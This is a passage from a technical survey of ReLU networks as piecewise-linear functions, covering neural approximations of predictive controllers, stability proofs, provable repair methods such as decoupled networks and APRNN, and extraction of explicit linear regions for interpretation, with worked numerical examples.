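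On the masses, the six-step partition was almost as good as the deep network but used over 200 times as much memory. The three-step partition used 20 times as much memory as the network and was clearly slower. The difference was larger on the pendulum, where the best refitted partition used 40 times as much memory as the deep network. That partition took almost twice as long to settle as the exact controller, while the network took 4% longer than the exact controller.

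The refitted controllers probably did worse because their borders were in the wrong places. Refitting can change the formulas but cannot move a border that suits only the shorter problem. It also does not force neighbouring formulas to agree, so the action may jump between regions. Karg and Lucia did not test how much each of these limitations contributed.

The comparison is strong evidence against reusing a shorter horizon's partition, but not against explicit partitions in general. A triangulation designed to approximate the long-horizon law might do better, but Karg and Lucia did not test one. They also could not compute search trees for horizons of three or more steps with the software they used. Better storage would shrink the exact table, but it would probably still be much larger than the deep network. For the masses, the table's formulas alone could take up to 11,585 numbers, while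 the network has 247.

Both deep networks ran on a cheap microcontroller with 32 kB of working memory, taking 1.6 and 3.8 milliseconds. The program code took up about 24 kB in each case, far more than the weights.

### Why a small error can matter

The exact controller can be designed so that it never runs out of valid plans and the plan's cost falls at every step until the system reaches its target. For the first guarantee, the designer requires every plan to end in a set of states where a simple backup rule is known to respect the limits. The controller then always has a valid plan at the next step, because it can follow the rest of the old plan and add one backup action. The second guarantee also requires a suitable cost for the final state.

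A network that approximates the control law has neither guarantee. Suppose the state changes from x to 2x + u, and both x and u must stay between −1 and 1. At x = 0.99, the action must be −0.98 or lower. If the exact controller chooses −1 and the network returns −0.95, an error that would be harmless near x = 0, the next state is 1.03. Even with the strongest allowed action, −1, the state then moves to 1.06 and 1.12, and it never returns to the allowed range.

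### Projection and statistical checks

Limits on the action alone are easy to enforce by clipping the network's output, as Karg and Lucia did in both simulations. For limits on the state, they propose projection, which replaces the network's action with the nearest one that keeps the next state in a control-invariant set. This is a set of allowed states in which every state has an allowed action that keeps the next state in the set. Projection still requires solving an optimization problem at each step, but only for one action rather than a whole plan. Finding an invariant set can also be difficult.

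In the example, every state between −1 and 1 belongs to the invariant set. Projection changes the action from −0.95 to −0.98, and the next state is exactly 1. The only safe action there is −1, which keeps the state at 1 forever. So projection enforces the limits but does not guarantee that the system reaches its target. Karg and Lucia leave stability outside the scope of their work.

They also used simulated runs to find sets of starting states from which the network alone would probably stay within the limits. One method fits an ellipsoid that excludes all observed failures, and the other uses a support vector machine, which learns a more flexible boundary. The last column gives a lower bound, with more than 99.9% confidence, on the probability that a run starting in the set stays within the limits.

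| System | Safe set | Size relative to the exact controller's | Probability of respecting the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | Ellipsoid | 70.5% | At least 98.5% |
| Masses | Support vector machine | 98.3% | At least 96.9% |
| Pendulum | Ellipsoid | 53.3% | At least 97.0% |
| Pendulum | Support vector machine | 83.1% | At least 95.1% |

The ellipsoids had no failures in the validation runs, so their bounds are more cautious than necessary. Karg and Lucia used Hoeffding's inequality, which takes about 17,000 runs to give a bound of 98.5% at this confidence, even if none fails. An exact binomial calculation gives about 99.96% for the same result. Both bounds apply only to runs of the same length, with starting states drawn in the same way as the test data.

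### Bounding the gap to the exact controller

*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) proves stability by comparing a ReLU network with the exact law over a whole set of states. The difference between the two is also piecewise linear. The method computes its largest size and its maximum rate of change using mixed-integer optimization, which combines continuous and yes-or-no variables.

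Both numbers matter, as the one-step example shows. A constant error of 0.05 near the target changes the action to −x/2 + 0.05, and the state settles at 0.1 instead of 0. An error of 0.1x vanishes at the target, and each step multiplies the state by 0.6, so the state still converges to 0. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) extends the method to uncertain systems. The calculation is exact, but its worst-case difficulty grows quickly with the number of units, as with other verification problems.

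Another approach is to design the original controller to tolerate the network's errors. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, did this for a chemical reactor with four state variables. Their controller tolerates errors of up to 0.05 in the action, or 10% of its range. To keep the network within this bound, they use the inequality

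error at x ≤ error at a nearby training point + (L₁ + L₂) × distance to that point,

where L₁ and L₂ are the maximum slopes of the controller and the network. With a training error of at most 0.01 and slopes of 3.15 and 3.5, every state must be within 0.006 of a training point. This took 6.4 million training points for a network with only 2,305 weights and constants. At the same spacing, a fifth state variable with a similar range could multiply the number of points by 60 or more. The finished network is small, but certifying it runs into the same exponential growth as a grid.

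The network was 35 times faster than the original controller, and its largest error in 16,000 test evaluations was 0.0009. However, the guarantee depends on the controller's maximum slope, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from 10,000 points. The system is nonlinear and the network uses a smooth activation function, so neither control law is piecewise linear.

In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) instead correct the network's plan by convex optimization and bound how much worse the corrected plan is than the best one. If the bound holds for every state in a suitable region, the system approaches a neighbourhood of its target. Their sampling method shows only that the bound holds for most states, with high confidence. They note that this alone does not prove stability, because the system might visit one of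 the exceptions. Their example is a pair of connected water tanks.

### How far proofs of stability reach

A proof of stability can use a Lyapunov function instead of comparing the network with an exact controller. Like stored energy, this function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. Finding such a function for a neural controller proves that the system approaches its target from every state in a suitable region.

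*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) trains a second ReLU network as the Lyapunov function, lists all its linear regions, and uses this explicit partition to prove a property of the first network. Within each region, the function is positive everywhere except at the target if it is positive at every vertex other than the target. Its slopes are also constant, so the program only has to check that the function always decreases as the system moves. If a check fails, the program adds the failing state to the training data and tries again.

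This took 11 seconds for a pendulum controller with two state variables and 53 minutes for a robot-arm controller with four. Two other tools reached the one-hour time limit on the arm, and a third stopped with an error. The proof for the arm covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target position. Hyperlyve also handled an epidemic model with ten state variables in 77 seconds, but that system has no controller. All these proofs leave out a tiny region around the target when checking that the function decreases.

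General-purpose network verifiers can check the same condition. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) shows how to set up this check for states where the Lyapunov function lies between two positive values. The 2026 verification competition included a similar benchmark for a drone moving in two dimensions. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies directly only to that approximation.

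For the spacecraft, Silva and Silvestre proved the stability of an explicit controller with six state variables and an 11-step horizon. They calculated the exact set of states the system could reach at each step. After four steps, every run from the chosen starting set is in a region where the controller uses a single linear formula, and it stays there. With disturbances five times as large as they estimated, reaching this region took six steps. Applying the formula repeatedly then brings the spacecraft to its target. The proof uses a linear model of the spacecraft's motion and treats the difference from the true motion as a bounded disturbance. They estimated the bound by comparing the model with the true motion on a grid of states, so this guarantee also depends partly on sampling.

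## Repairing a network by freezing its linear regions

When a network breaks a rule, a verifier can often find an input that causes the failure. Engineers then have to correct the network without damaging what it already does well. Retraining is slow, can introduce new errors and may need data that are private or lost. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a method that computes a correction and proves that it works. The method keeps the network's linear regions fixed and changes only the network's outputs within them.

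### Two jobs for one weight

Their example is a network with one input. For positive x it computes

y = −h₂ + h₃, with h₂ = ReLU(x) and h₃ = ReLU(x − 1).

A third unit, h₁, is on only for negative inputs. The output is −x for x between 0 and 1, and −1 for larger x.

Suppose the weight from x to h₃ rises from 1 to 2, so that h₃ = ReLU(2x − 1). The slope of y where h₃ is on changes from 0 to 1, and the point where h₃ switches on moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Sotoudeh and Thakur call this coupling, because one weight controls both the formula in a region and the position of the region's border.

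Coupling makes repair difficult. If w is the weight from x to h₃, the output at x = 0.75 is −0.75 + ReLU(0.75w − 1). Raising w doesn't change the output until w reaches 4/3, after which the output rises. In a large network, a solver must determine which units switch for every candidate set of weights. The problem is NP-hard even when only one layer may change and the rule covers only a finite list of inputs. According to Sotoudeh and Thakur, an earlier exact method by Goldberger and colleagues could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network after running for a few days.

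### One copy for the regions, another for the values

A decoupled network consists of two copies of the original. The activation copy runs as usual, but the decoupled network uses only its on/off pattern. The value copy produces the output, and each of its units is on or off according to the matching unit in the activation copy. A value unit can therefore output a negative number if its matching unit is on.

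An ordinary network with two hidden layers has slopes A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁, where the D's are the masks that record which units are on. In the decoupled network the slopes are

B₃D₂B₂D₁B₁,

and the masks still come from the A's. At the start the B's equal the A's, so the decoupled network computes the original function. The repair then changes one of the B's. For any given input the masks are constants, so the output is linear in the entries of that matrix and in the same layer's constants. If two layers changed at once, their changes would multiply each other and the output would no longer be linear in them.

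Upper and lower limits on the output at a given input therefore become linear inequalities in the weight changes. Finding the smallest change that satisfies them all is a linear program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. The size of the change can be measured by the sum or the maximum of the absolute weight changes. If no change satisfies all the inequalities, the solver proves that none exists.

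### Solving the example

Sotoudeh and Thakur require an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The original network returns −0.5 and −1. Let Δ₂ and Δ₃ be the changes to the value weights from x to h₂ and h₃, and Δ₄ the change to h₃'s constant. Only h₂ is on at 0.5, and both units are on at 1.5, so the requirements are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.

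The first line requires Δ₂ to be between 0.6 and 1. The smallest choice, 0.6, also leaves the least to correct in the second line, which becomes 1.7 ≤ 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 1.9. Each unit of Δ₃ adds 1.5 to the middle expression, compared with 1 for Δ₄, so the smallest total change has Δ₃ = 1.7/1.5 ≈ 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0. The repaired network returns −0.8 and −0.2, and the changes add up to 1.733.

The method can also enforce a rule on infinitely many inputs. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. This interval overlaps two linear regions, which meet at 1. The function remains linear in each, so checking the ends of both parts is enough. Sotoudeh and Thakur call these ends key points. The point 1 counts twice, once for each side, because the two formulas may now give different outputs there. At 0.5, the upper limit requires Δ₂ ≥ −0.2. At 1, approached from the left,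 the lower limit requires Δ₂ ≤ −0.2. So Δ₂ must be −0.2, and the network then satisfies the rule without any other change.

### A jump at the frozen border

In an ordinary network, a unit's sum is zero when it switches, so switching cannot cause a jump. A value unit switches when its partner's sum is zero, but its own sum may not be zero at that point. For example, doubling the value weight into h₃ makes that unit's sum 2x − 1, which equals 1 when the unit switches on at x = 1, so the network's output jumps from −1 to 0.

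| | y at 0.5 | y just below 1 | y just above 1 | y at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ordinary network, weight into h₃ doubled | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decoupled network, value weight into h₃ doubled | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decoupled network after the two-point repair | −0.8 | −1.6 | −0.47 | −0.2 |

The two-point repair meets both requirements but leaves a jump of 1.13 between the two points. It also changes the function far from them. At x = 10, the original network returns −1 and the repaired one returns 4.33.

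In this example, adding the equation Δ₃ + Δ₄ = 0 would remove the jump by keeping the value unit's sum at zero when x = 1. The smallest repair would then have Δ₃ = 3.4 and Δ₄ = −3.4, and the total size of the changes would be 7.4 instead of 1.733. With more inputs, a first-layer unit's value sum would have to be zero along a whole hyperplane, so the repair could only multiply the sum by a constant. Repairing the output layer instead avoids the problem, because both copies then have identical hidden units and the result is an ordinary, continuous ReLU network.

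The same correction is much simpler with a triangulation. If the function has vertices at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the engineer overwrites the values at 0.5 and 1.5 with −0.8 and −0.2. The function stays continuous, keeps its value of −1 at x = 1, and does not change beyond 2. If 0.5 and 1.5 are not vertices, the engineer has to add them or solve a small linear program.

Both models have a frozen partition, and their outputs are linear in the numbers being edited. Neighbouring cells that share vertex values still agree on their shared boundary after an edit, but neighbouring regions of a decoupled network may not, even though they share weights. Editing a unit's weights also affects every region where that unit is on. This is sometimes useful, because correcting the output for a few inputs can also correct it for similar ones.

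### Misclassified photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur first tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they restricted to nine kinds of object. The network correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary test photographs, but only 18.6% of 752 photographs from a collection that image classifiers commonly get wrong. The goal was to repair the network so that it classified all 752 correctly.

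The repair corrected all 752 problem images but lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on the problem images, also corrected all of them but lowered accuracy by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on its settings. A more cautious version stopped early and did not lower accuracy, but it left more than 80% of the problem images uncorrected.

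The 5.3-point loss is for the best layer, which Sotoudeh and Thakur identified using the same ordinary photographs on which they report the loss. Repairing the worst layer lost 58.8 points. The ordinary test set had only about 500 photographs, so 5.3 points is about 26 of them. Even so, repair lost much less accuracy than fine-tuning, and it also lost less with 100, 200 or 400 problem images. Repairing the best layer took eight and a half minutes, but trying all ten layers in sequence took over four hours, compared with one to three hours for fine-tuning.

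The linear program minimizes the change in the weights, not the change in the function. The large difference between layers shows that the two can be only loosely related.

### Foggy digits

The second test used a handwritten-digit classifier that was right on 96.5% of clean images and 19.5% of images with artificial fog. Each repair instruction covered a line of images, from a clean digit to the same digit in full fog, and required the correct answer at every point on that line. A hundred such lines produced 16,024 key points.

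The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on clean digits and gained on foggy digits in a separate test set.

| Method | Lost, 10 lines | Gained, 10 lines | Lost, 100 lines | Gained, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of the second layer | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Repair of the last layer | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, faster learning rate | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 |
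| Fine-tuning, slower learning rate | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 |

With ten lines, repair was clearly better. With 100, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate gained 14 to 17 points more on foggy digits than repair did, and its drop in accuracy on clean digits was between those of the two repairs. Fine-tuning took 1.6 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for repairing the last layer and 11 minutes for the second. The reasons to use provable repair are therefore its guarantee and its lower sensitivity to settings, rather than better average accuracy. Fine-tuning used only sampled points from each line and gives no guarantee for the rest. At the higher learning rate, one run with 50 lines never converged and lost 85 points.

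### A collision-avoidance network

The third test used the ACAS Xu network that breaks the rule about large vertical separation. After a "weak left" advisory, this rule allows either "weak left" or "clear of conflict". A linear program cannot express a choice between two advisories, so at each key point Sotoudeh and Thakur required the one that the network had ranked higher before the repair.

The network has five inputs, and its linear regions could be listed only on two-dimensional slices. The repair used ten random slices that contained violations, which gave more than 150,000 key points. It took 21 seconds and changed only the output layer, so the network stayed continuous.

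| | Provable repair | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violations remaining, of 5,466 outside the repair set | 290 | 216 |
| New errors, among 5,466 previously correct points | 0 | 650 |

On a sample from the slices, the original network made three errors and the fine-tuned network made 181. Sotoudeh and Thakur stopped fine-tuning after 78 minutes, before it had finished.

A two-dimensional slice has no volume in a five-dimensional space, so the proof covers almost none of the encounters the rule applies to. The repair also corrected about 95% of the other violations because the network's regions share weights, but this is a test result, not a guarantee, and 290 violations remained.

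### Why some repairs do not exist

In the collision-avoidance test, the solver proved that no layer except the last had a valid repair. With all 752 photographs, two of SqueezeNet's ten layers had no valid repair, and the solver ran out of time on a third layer.

Freezing the regions can make a repair impossible. Suppose the output must be at most 0.4 at x = 2.5, at least 0.5 at x = 3, and at most 0.5 at x = 3.5. If all three points lie in one region, the output at 3 is the average of the outputs at 2.5 and 3.5, so it is at most 0.45. Changing the value weights can't fix this, because the function needs a new bend. A triangulation with all three points in one cell fails in the same way, but the engineer can add a vertex at 3. Limiting the repair to one layer can also rule out solutions, since the same few weights must satisfy the inequalities at every key point.

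The number of regions limits the method more severely. For a network with m units, Sotoudeh and Thakur expect the number to grow roughly like mⁿ on an n-dimensional set of inputs. Their software could handle lines in the input space of large networks and planes in that of medium-sized ones. Methods for listing regions have since improved. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a parallel algorithm that can find all the regions of networks with thousands of units, but notes that most modern networks have at least ten times as many units.

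### Keeping the ordinary architecture

In *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) repair an ordinary network without making a second copy of it or listing its linear regions. Their tool, APRNN, chooses an on/off pattern for each set of inputs in the rule and requires the new weights to produce that pattern at every corner of the set. If a unit's sum has the same sign at all the corners, it has that sign everywhere between them. The network is then linear on the whole set, so its output only needs to be checked at the corners.

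The earlier rule, that y must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5, shows the difference. In the original network, h₃ switches on in the middle of this interval. APRNN could keep h₃ off throughout by lowering its constant from −1 to −1.5. Reducing the weight into h₂ to 0.4 and setting the output's constant to −0.2 then gives y = −0.4x − 0.2, which falls from −0.4 to −0.8 across the interval. This repair moves the border to 1.5 without creating a jump in the function.

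APRNN keeps these conditions linear by changing the weights of one layer at a time, together with the constants of that layer and later ones. It may first adjust earlier layers to make the network linear on the required sets. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so APRNN can miss a repair that exists. But it can give nearby points different patterns, which let it solve a three-point problem like the one above.

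Tao, Nawas and colleagues compared four methods by using each to correct another digit classifier's answers on 100 images of foggy digits. REASSURE adds a small patch network for each faulty region, and the patch's effect fades out beyond the region's borders. Another method, a lookup table, just stores the correct answers for the 100 images.

| Method | Points lost on clean digits | Points gained on other foggy digits | Repair time |
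|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.3 | 31.5 | 5 s |
| Decoupled network | 2.1 | 23.3 | 187 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | under 1 s |

REASSURE comes closest to editing a vertex value, because its changes are local and continuous. Its patches neither helped nor harmed the network elsewhere. In another test, patching 500 regions enlarged a network from 150,210 parameters to 318 million.

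APRNN also works on much larger networks. It corrected 50 misclassified photographs in ResNet152, which has 60 million parameters, but lowered the network's accuracy by 1.3 points. The decoupled method ran out of memory on the same task.

### A triangulation imposed on a network

APRNN's most notable result is a repair of the same ACAS Xu network. Tao, Nawas and colleagues divided all the inputs covered by five safety rules into boxes and cut each box into 120 simplices, making 27,600 simplices in total. After 102 seconds, APRNN returned an ordinary ReLU network that provably obeys all five rules on all these inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur had been able to guarantee only one rule, on ten slices.

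The repaired network is linear on each simplex. In the part of the input space that the rules cover, its creases can therefore lie only on the borders of the simplices, and its outputs at the corners determine its outputs at all other points. On that part of the input space, the repair makes the network a piecewise-linear function on a predetermined partition, although the function is still stored as weights.

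Forcing a network to be linear on so many cells could damage advisories that were already correct. Tao, Nawas and colleagues report the running time for this experiment but not how much damage it caused. In a smaller test on the same network, they repaired 24 boxes that contained violations. The repair corrected all 169,625 violations in a separate test set and introduced errors at 0.6% of 284 million previously correct points.

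The number of corners limits APRNN, just as the number of regions limits the decoupled method. When 16 pixels of a digit image could vary, the repair had to handle 2¹⁶ = 65,536 corners and took 3.7 hours. The whole image has 784 pixels, so letting all of them vary would give 2⁷⁸⁴ corners.

### Bounds instead of fixed patterns

Newer methods avoid both lists by bounding each unit's output. For example, if a unit's sum z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between 0 and (z + 1)/2, whether the unit is on or off. Carrying such straight-line bounds through the layers gives limits on the network's output. The limits are valid but may be too loose to prove a rule that the network satisfies.

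Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, express these limits in terms of the new weights, so a solver can choose weights whose limits satisfy the rule. They used the method to edit image classifiers, a language model that classifies sentiment, and networks from the annual verification competition.

Ma, Wang and colleagues argue in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) that requiring a fixed on/off pattern rules out many good repairs. They also criticize APRNN and the decoupled method for changing mainly the last layers, which can disturb correct decisions. Their tool, ProRepair, instead finds a box of intermediate values that the later layers already turn into correct outputs, then adjusts the early layers to map the faulty inputs into that box. If the bounds don't prove the rule for a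 set of inputs, ProRepair splits the set and tries again.

ProRepair repaired all 36 networks in a test of safety rules, compared with eight for the best earlier method. Another test involved removing a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. APRNN's repair reduced accuracy by nearly 40%, and ProRepair's reduced it by 1.5%. These results suggest that freezing the on/off patterns made the mathematics easy but often restricted the repair unnecessarily.

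Nawas, Tao and Thakur extend repair to transformers, which are not piecewise linear, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*. Their method guarantees correct answers on a chosen set of images. Tao and Thakur (2025) enforce limits on a network's slopes at chosen inputs in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*. These limits can enforce monotonicity at those inputs, whereas a lookup table's edge inequalities guarantee it everywhere.

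### Repair without a proof, and how hard repair is

Some recent methods do not aim for a proof. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) counts a repair as successful if the measured rate of violations falls below a threshold and accuracy on clean data does not drop too far. This standard may be enough for an image classifier, but it does not rule out remaining dangerous inputs.

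A common compromise alternates between verification and repair. A verifier finds an input for which the network breaks the rule, a repair method corrects the network's behavior on that input, and the loop continues until the verifier finds no more such inputs. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective* (2023) proves that this loop always ends for linear models and single ReLU units, but can run forever for a more general class of problems.

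Repair is probably harder than verification in the worst case. A verifier must determine whether any input breaks the rule, while a repair method must determine whether any choice of weights prevents every input from breaking it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies repairs that may change only a limited number of weights. If the new weights come from a finite grid, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᴾ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. The paper conjectures that repair is among the hardest problems in that class.

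It also notes that practical tools search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding can undo a minimal repair because such a repair often meets its limits exactly. In the two-point example, storing Δ₃ as 1.133 instead of 1.1333… gives an output of −0.2005 at x = 1.5, just below the limit of −0.2. Engineers therefore need to leave a small margin in the inequalities or verify the network again after rounding.

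## Extracting an explicit partition from a trained ReLU network

Repair methods use a network's linear regions to change its outputs. These regions can also help explain the network, because writing out each region's borders and formula turns the weights into an explicit partition. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu et al., 2018) describes OpenBox, a method for doing this.

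### The formula and borders of one region

OpenBox runs the network on one input and records which hidden units are on. With this pattern fixed, each unit's weighted sum is a linear function of the network's inputs. Requiring each sum to keep its sign gives one inequality per unit, and together the inequalities define the region of inputs that share the pattern.

*The Self-Simplifying Machine* (Knauth, 2020) gives a small example network with inputs x and y. Its first-layer sums are 3x + 2y + 2, −x + y − 1 and x − 1. Its second-layer sums are 2u₁ + u₂ − 5u₃ − 2 and 7u₂ − 4u₃ + 1, where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the first layer's outputs. The final output is v₁ − 4v₂ − 5, where v₁ and v₂ are the second layer's outputs.

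At the point (2, 1), the five sums are 10, −2, 1, 13 and −3, so the second unit of each layer is off. The first unit of the second layer then computes

2(3x + 2y + 2) − 5(x − 1) − 2 = x + 4y + 7,

and the output is x + 4y + 2, which equals 8 at this point. The network is a classifier, so 8 is the log-odds of "yes", a probability of 99.97%.

| Unit | State | Condition | Needed to describe the region? |
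|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 1 | on | 3x + 2y + 2 > 0 | No |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | off | −x + y − 1 ≤ 0 | Yes |
| Layer 1, unit 3 | on | x − 1 > 0 | No |
| Layer 2, unit 1 | on | x + 4y + 7 > 0 | Yes |
| Layer 2, unit 2 | off | 5 − 4x ≤ 0 | Yes |

The last condition requires x to be at least 1.25, which makes x > 1 redundant. The first condition also follows from the last two. OpenBox removes redundant inequalities, which leaves three borders here.

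In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) use the same kind of formula to answer what-if questions. In the example, lowering x from 2 to 1.5 lowers the output by 0.5. Such answers are exact only while the changed input stays in the region, though Barua and colleagues describe them as free of approximation. If x falls to 1.2, the formula gives 7.2 but the network returns 6.4.

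### Regions that contain data

A complete explicit partition must include every region. Stargalla and colleagues proved that just counting the regions is #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer.

Counting a ReLU network's regions can be hard when the network has many inputs, as an example built from a graph shows. Suppose each node of the graph has an input, and each edge has a ReLU unit that computes the difference between the inputs at its two ends. The unit's state depends on which input is larger, so each region, ignoring ties, corresponds to drawing an arrow along every edge from the larger value to the smaller. These arrows can never form a loop. A triangle has eight possible sets of arrows, two of which are loops, so its network has six regions. Counting the loop-free sets for a general graph is #P-hard. For a fixed number of inputs, however, a program can list all the regions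 of a one-layer network in polynomial time.

OpenBox avoids the problem by listing only the regions that contain training data. It goes through the training examples and adds a region for each new activation pattern, so the work grows linearly with the number of examples. If a later input falls in an unlisted region, the program can add that region too. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) take the same approach in Aletheia, a toolkit described in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*.

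| Data | Source | Inputs | Hidden units | Training examples | Regions with data | Examples per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | Chu and colleagues | 2 | 22 | 20,000 | 266 | 75 |
| Photographs of boots and bags | Chu and colleagues | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 78 | 103 |
| Photographs of coats and pullovers | Chu and colleagues | 784 | 10 | 8,000 | 23 | 348 |
| Noisy wave | Sudjianto and colleagues | 1 | 160 | 1,600 | 64 | 25 |
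| Two noisy circles | Sudjianto and colleagues | 2 | 160 | 1,600 | 530 | 3 |
| Boston house prices | Sudjianto and colleagues | 13 | 40 | about 400 | 155 | 2.6 |
| Credit applications (FICO) | Sudjianto and colleagues | 35 | 160 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | 1.1 |

These counts are far below the theoretical maximum. With 22 hidden units, about four million patterns are possible, of which only 266 appeared. But the network for the credit data used almost as many formulas as it had training examples. The networks with ten hidden units had far fewer regions, even with 784 inputs.

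Chu and colleagues also trained networks with non-negative and sparse weights. This reduced the number of regions from 78 to 3 for boots and bags and from 23 to 18 for coats and pullovers, with almost no loss of test accuracy. In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, one region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, and its formula classified 89.4% of them correctly. Applied to the whole training set, that formula would be right on at least 88% of the images. Logistic regression, which also uses a single linear formula, reached 84.7%. The network's advantage over logistic regression in this test therefore came largely from having a better linear formula rather than from having several.

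### Merging 62 regions into three

Sudjianto and colleagues applied their toolkit to predicting which home loans would default, using Wells Fargo data that they had modified for confidentiality. About 1% of the million loans defaulted, so they drew a sample with equal numbers of defaulted and non-defaulted loans. The network had two hidden layers of five units each and 55 inputs, including the borrower's credit score and the loan's size relative to the home's value.

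The roughly 6,600 training loans fell into 62 regions. The largest contained 2,303 loans, while 14 regions contained either a single loan or only loans with the same outcome. A linear model fitted only to the loans in one of these 14 regions would be meaningless, but the network's formula there also depends on weights learned from other loans.

The merging procedure represents each region by the average of its training examples and links it to the regions with the nearest averages. It then repeatedly merges linked groups whose formulas have similar slopes and constants. Any group that is still small, say under 30 examples, joins the nearest large one. Finally, it discards the network's formulas and fits a new linear model to the data in each group. The modeller can choose the number of groups by trying several values.

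For the home loans, this left three groups. The AUC figures below are for the training data.

| Group | Loans | Share that defaulted | AUC within the group | AUC of the group's formula on all loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle credit quality | 5,602 | 46.0% | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Low credit quality | 747 | 90.4% | 0.680 | 0.584 |
| High credit quality | 219 | 14.6% | 0.987 | 0.736 |

The groups are intuitive, and their formulas differ. Credit score and loan size matter most in the middle group, while in the low-quality group the most important input is whether the borrower is already behind on payments. A longer prediction horizon lowers the estimated risk in the low-quality group and raises it in the high-quality group, which Sudjianto and colleagues consider consistent with credit theory. The high-quality formula has 55 slopes, but its group contains only about 32 defaults, so its AUC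 of 0.987 probably reflects overfitting.

Sudjianto and colleagues report that merging raised the test AUC from 0.8316 to 0.8388, and they conclude that most of the network's regions were redundant. Elsewhere in the same case study, they give the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would mean that merging slightly lowered the AUC. Either change is small, given that merging reduced the model from 62 formulas to three.

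Even three formulas may be more than the task needs. The middle group's formula alone had an AUC of 0.854 on all the training loans, compared with 0.853 for the three formulas together. The refitted models also used a penalty on large slopes, which could explain some of the improvement on test data. The case study does not include a single penalized logistic regression fitted to all the loans, which would have been a useful comparison.

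On the other data sets, the effect of merging depended on how curved the true function was. Over 100 runs on the credit-application data, merging left an average of 1.6 groups and raised the AUC slightly, from 0.800 to 0.805. In one run, all 7,423 regions merged into one, so logistic regression was enough. For the two circles, merging to about nine groups lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. For the wave, merging to about ten groups gave a squared error almost 50% higher than the network's.

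The merged model is simpler but no longer exact, and its output can jump where two groups meet. Using the merged model still requires the original network, because a program finds an input's group by computing the input's activation pattern and looking it up in a table. A merged group can have an irregular shape that no single list of linear inequalities describes.

Knauth's flattening method removes this dependence by building a new network with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes one of the extracted formulas. For the home loans, a network with three such units reached a test AUC of 0.8368 after further training. Its regions are easy to describe because each unit switches on or off at one fixed hyperplane.

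### What an exact formula can miss

The exact formula for a region shows how the output responds to small changes in the input. If the region is tiny, the formula may not apply to any change a person cares about. For example, a loan applicant may want to know what would happen if their income rose by 10%, but that increase could move the input through several regions with different formulas.

A small network in Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, shows how misleading a local slope can be. Near the point (1, 4), both units in its first layer are on, and the output is

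(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1 = 5 − 2x₁.

The two units' responses to x₂ cancel, so x₂ has no effect in the exact formula. But if x₂ falls below 3, the second unit switches off and the output has a slope of 1 in x₂. Lowering x₂ from 4 to 1 reduces the output from 3 to 1.

Lim and colleagues propose explaining the prediction by only the paths through the network that support it. Here, that means keeping x₂ − x₁ and leaving out the second unit. The result shows that x₂ matters, but it attributes to x₂ an effect on the output that x₂ does not have near (1, 4). Calculating the output over a realistic range of x₂ avoids both problems but takes more work than reading off one formula.

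Small regions do not always have erratic formulas. In the credit-application network, Sudjianto and colleagues found that many of the largest regions had similar slopes, and that some of their formulas performed better on the whole data set than within their own regions. It is therefore useful to compare a region's formula with those of neighbouring regions, because if they agree, the explanation covers a much larger area than one region. Chu and colleagues found that for about half of their test images, the formula was identical to that of the image's nearest neighbour.

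### How training changes the regions near the data

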